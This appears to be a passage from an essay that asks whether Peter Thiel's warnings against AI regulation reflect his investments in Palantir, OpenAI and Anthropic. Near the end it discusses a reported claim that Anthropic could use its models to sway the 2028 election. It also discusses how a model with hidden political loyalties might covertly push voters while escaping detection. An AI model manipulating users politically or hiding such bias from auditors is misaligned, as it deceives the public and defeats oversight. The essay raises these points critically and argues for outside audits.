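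Anthropic then asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and early in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld", by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), reports that an appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one, although a federal court in California had found in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

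The quarrel was between a Palantir supplier and Palantir's largest customer. Karp told CNBC in March that Palantir's products still worked with Claude and would probably use other models in future. At an investors' conference that month, he warned that if technology companies took away people's office jobs and also let down the military, the government would nationalise their technology. So he too worries about the state taking over AI, but his remedy is to keep the state satisfied.

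In 2018 Thiel warned about mass surveillance by AI and called the technology communist. In this dispute, Anthropic asked for a limit on such surveillance and the Pentagon refused. The judges in the majority accepted the government's argument that a company that can influence its models after selling them is a security risk. That is a reasonable worry about any supplier, but it does not make the surveillance less dangerous. Thiel's own argument about central control gives him a reason to want Anthropic's limit, whatever he thinks of the company.

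### Who would gain from less regulation

Lichtenberg makes the charge of self-interest most fully. He calls Thiel's Antichrist "a composite portrait of everyone who would constrain his portfolio" and says that Palantir's business depends on light oversight of surveillance. He also grants that the theology may be sincere and that Thiel uses serious sources.

Thiel's investments do not refute his arguments. His claim that nobody could reverse a world state once it existed is true or false no matter who owns Palantir shares, and readers can check the reasoning for themselves. His motives matter when readers have to take his word for something, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose Thiel had no money at stake, and would warn against AI regulation with a probability of 90 per cent if he had studied it and found it dangerous, but only 10 per cent if he had found it harmless. His warning should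 then multiply a listener's odds that he found regulation dangerous by nine. If his investments raise the second figure to 60 per cent, the warning should multiply those odds by only 1.5, which makes his opinion much weaker evidence.

The charge of self-interest is especially relevant to Thiel's ranking of a world state above the other great dangers. He gives no odds, and he told Cowen that the question was not really empirical. Anyone who accepts the ranking is relying on his judgment, and so has good reason to ask about his investments.

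What he owns gives him a stake in some rules and hardly any in others.

| Rule | Who wants it | Likely effect on Thiel |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and incident reports for the largest AI models | Many AI safety groups | A small cost to OpenAI and Anthropic, and almost none to Palantir |
| A treaty to halt more capable AI | MIRI | A large loss on OpenAI and Anthropic; Palantir could go on using existing models |
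| Limits on combining government records | Privacy campaigners | A direct loss to Palantir, which sells the means of combining them |
| A single 5 per cent tax on the wealth of California's billionaires | A health workers' union | About $1.9 billion on a fortune of $37.7 billion, if it applied to him |

AI safety advocacy poses little threat to Palantir, which Lichtenberg puts first, and the company might even profit from it. A state that wanted to watch "every keystroke", as Thiel imagines, would need software to make sense of what it collected. Thiel's self-interest is much clearer on tax. Fortune reports that he has given money to fight the California proposal, and in the San Francisco lectures he complained about tax treaties and said that a world state would probably have very high taxes. Lichtenberg's charge therefore fits Thiel's remarks about hiding money better than his remarks about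 Yudkowsky.

Thiel's 2019 attack on Google is the clearest case of a conflict of interest in AI policy. Palantir took over part of Project Maven, the drone contract he blamed Google for dropping, and Maven has since become one of Palantir's most important military programmes. This work gave him a more direct interest than his seat on Facebook's board did. He may well have believed everything he said, but readers of his *New York Times* article would still have wanted to know that his own company competed for such contracts.

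Just after Trump's second election victory, Fortune (2024) wrote that Thiel's old investments in government contractors would probably benefit from his closeness to people in power. Palantir's growing government sales have supported this prediction, although its sales to companies, which depend less on politics, grew even faster.

### What Founders Fund owns

Thiel has put money into laboratories whose founders took the dangers of AI seriously. Founders Fund was an early investor in DeepMind and sold its stake when Google bought the company in 2014. OpenAI's founding announcement in December 2015 names Thiel among the donors who had together committed $1 billion to the organization, then purely a nonprofit. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that Founders Fund and several other firms had bought OpenAI shares.

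The Anthropic stake is newer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026), which relays the company's announcement of 12 February, lists Founders Fund among five firms that co-led the round behind two main investors. The round's investors together bought just under 8 per cent of the company, and Founders Fund bought only part of that. Two months earlier, Thiel had told The Spectator, "I've been allergic to AI for a long time", so his partners at the fund may have been keener on the deal than he was.

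These holdings complicate the charge of self-interest. A halt to frontier AI would hurt both OpenAI and Anthropic, so Thiel's opposition to MIRI serves his financial interests. Milder rules, however, might benefit Anthropic, which David Sacks accuses of seeking regulation to burden its rivals. If Sacks is right, Founders Fund would profit from rules that Thiel says lead towards a world government, and his speeches would be costing his own investors money. If Sacks is wrong, Anthropic wants the rules even though they would place some burden on it.

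The investment in Anthropic strengthens the charge of inconsistency. In Nashville Thiel said that effective altruism had brainwashed many AI workers, and Anthropic is the leading company with the closest ties to that movement. Its head has asked the whole industry to slow down. A fund manager can buy shares in a company whose opinions he dislikes, and he owes his investors a good return. But Thiel tells his audiences that the freedom of the whole world is at stake, for ever, and someone who believed that might be expected to leave this investment to others.

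### Did he accuse Anthropic of planning to rig an election?

Later accounts of the unrecorded Aspen panel of June 2026 draw on the CNN report by Walters, but the fullest quotations about Anthropic come from Kew, who wrote for the Gateway Pundit, a right-wing site with a poor record on election stories. In Kew's version, Thiel called Anthropic a "woke liberal company" that was "winning the AI race". He suggested that it could use its models to "rig the elections in 2028" and would "completely outwit" any attempt by Elon Musk to counter it through X, his social network. In some retellings, Thiel accused Anthropic of planning to rig the 2028 presidential election for the Democrats, which is a stronger claim than the quotations support.

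"Could" is Kew's word, not part of a quotation. *Peter Thiel Called the Pope a Communist*, a blog post by developia, says at one point that Anthropic "would" rig the election and at another that it could influence it. The post also gives the wrong date for the panel. Thiel certainly raised the possibility, but nobody quotes him describing a plan or offering evidence of one. Kew reports that Anthropic declined to comment and referred reporters to an earlier post on election integrity and political bias.

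A company might sway voters through its chatbot, though it could not easily alter their votes, since almost all American ballots leave a paper record. In a *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates in the 2024 election. Trump supporters who talked to one that favoured Kamala Harris moved about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a political advertisement, though the participants knew they were in a study. Researchers who repeatedly put the same questions to a model could probably detect it pushing millions of users towards one party, but would find it harder to catch a model that singled out a few undecided voters.

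Anthropic's known political work is mostly public. *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* (Forlini, 2026) describes a programme to brief presidential candidates, which the company says is for "every serious candidate and elected official, in both parties". *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave the money to a group that supports AI safeguards. Another founder, Tom Brown, has begun to give to Republican causes. *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) compares this with the at least $276 million that Musk had spent since July to help Republicans in the midterms. That is far more than Amodei's donation, so if money is the measure, Musk was not the one who needed protection.

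Thiel has worried in some form since 2018 that a few people who control the best AI might use it to gain power over everyone else. That worry is still serious, and it is also an argument for regulation. Voters cannot see how a company has trained its model, so someone outside the company would have to test it for hidden political loyalties and publish the results. Thiel would need to explain how else anyone could find out whether his warning was true. AI safety advocates have asked for outside audits for years, and six companies, including Anthropic, have now agreed to hire auditors.

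### Does he mean it?

Holding an opinion before having money at stake is good evidence of sincerity, and Thiel does fairly well on this test. Bullard found that he encountered the idea of the world state as Antichrist in 1996, seven years before Palantir was founded and two before the company that became PayPal. He may not have believed it then, and by 2007, when he told Reason that a ban on technology would need a totalitarian world-state, he already owned shares in Palantir and Facebook. But he had no stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, which did not yet exist, and he was funding AI safety research that could never earn him anything.

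Thiel has also made remarks that might cost him money, which is evidence against the charge of self-interest. He called AI "communist" while running a data company, and told the Hoover Institution that science and technology feel "somewhat like a trap", with a violent and even apocalyptic side. Giorgio Cesarale and Matteo Pasquinelli, writing in e-flux, note that he gave the San Francisco lectures when investors were anxious about an AI bubble, which might suggest that he was defending the boom. But his hedge fund sold its whole holding in the chipmaker Nvidia, worth about $100 million, in the quarter that ended the day after his third lecture. Someone trying to raise the price of AI shares would more likely have kept them.

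The evidence on the other side lies in what Thiel chooses to emphasise. He has named a climate campaigner, a philosopher and an AI researcher as servants of the Antichrist, though none of them has run a surveillance system. He has criticised banks, tax treaties, the European Union's greens and the pope, and in 2019 he criticised Google for building centralised AI, but he has been much gentler with Palantir, which he chairs. Leaving out his own business need not be dishonest, because people seldom see themselves as part of a danger they have spent years describing.

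To offer stronger evidence against the charge of self-interest, Thiel would have to act against his own interests. He could back a law that stopped American agencies from pooling citizens' records, which would follow from what he said in 2018 and would take business away from Palantir. He could also use his votes as a founder to keep its software out of any system that tracks people across borders. Both steps are possible without a world government, and either would do more to persuade people who doubt him than another lecture.
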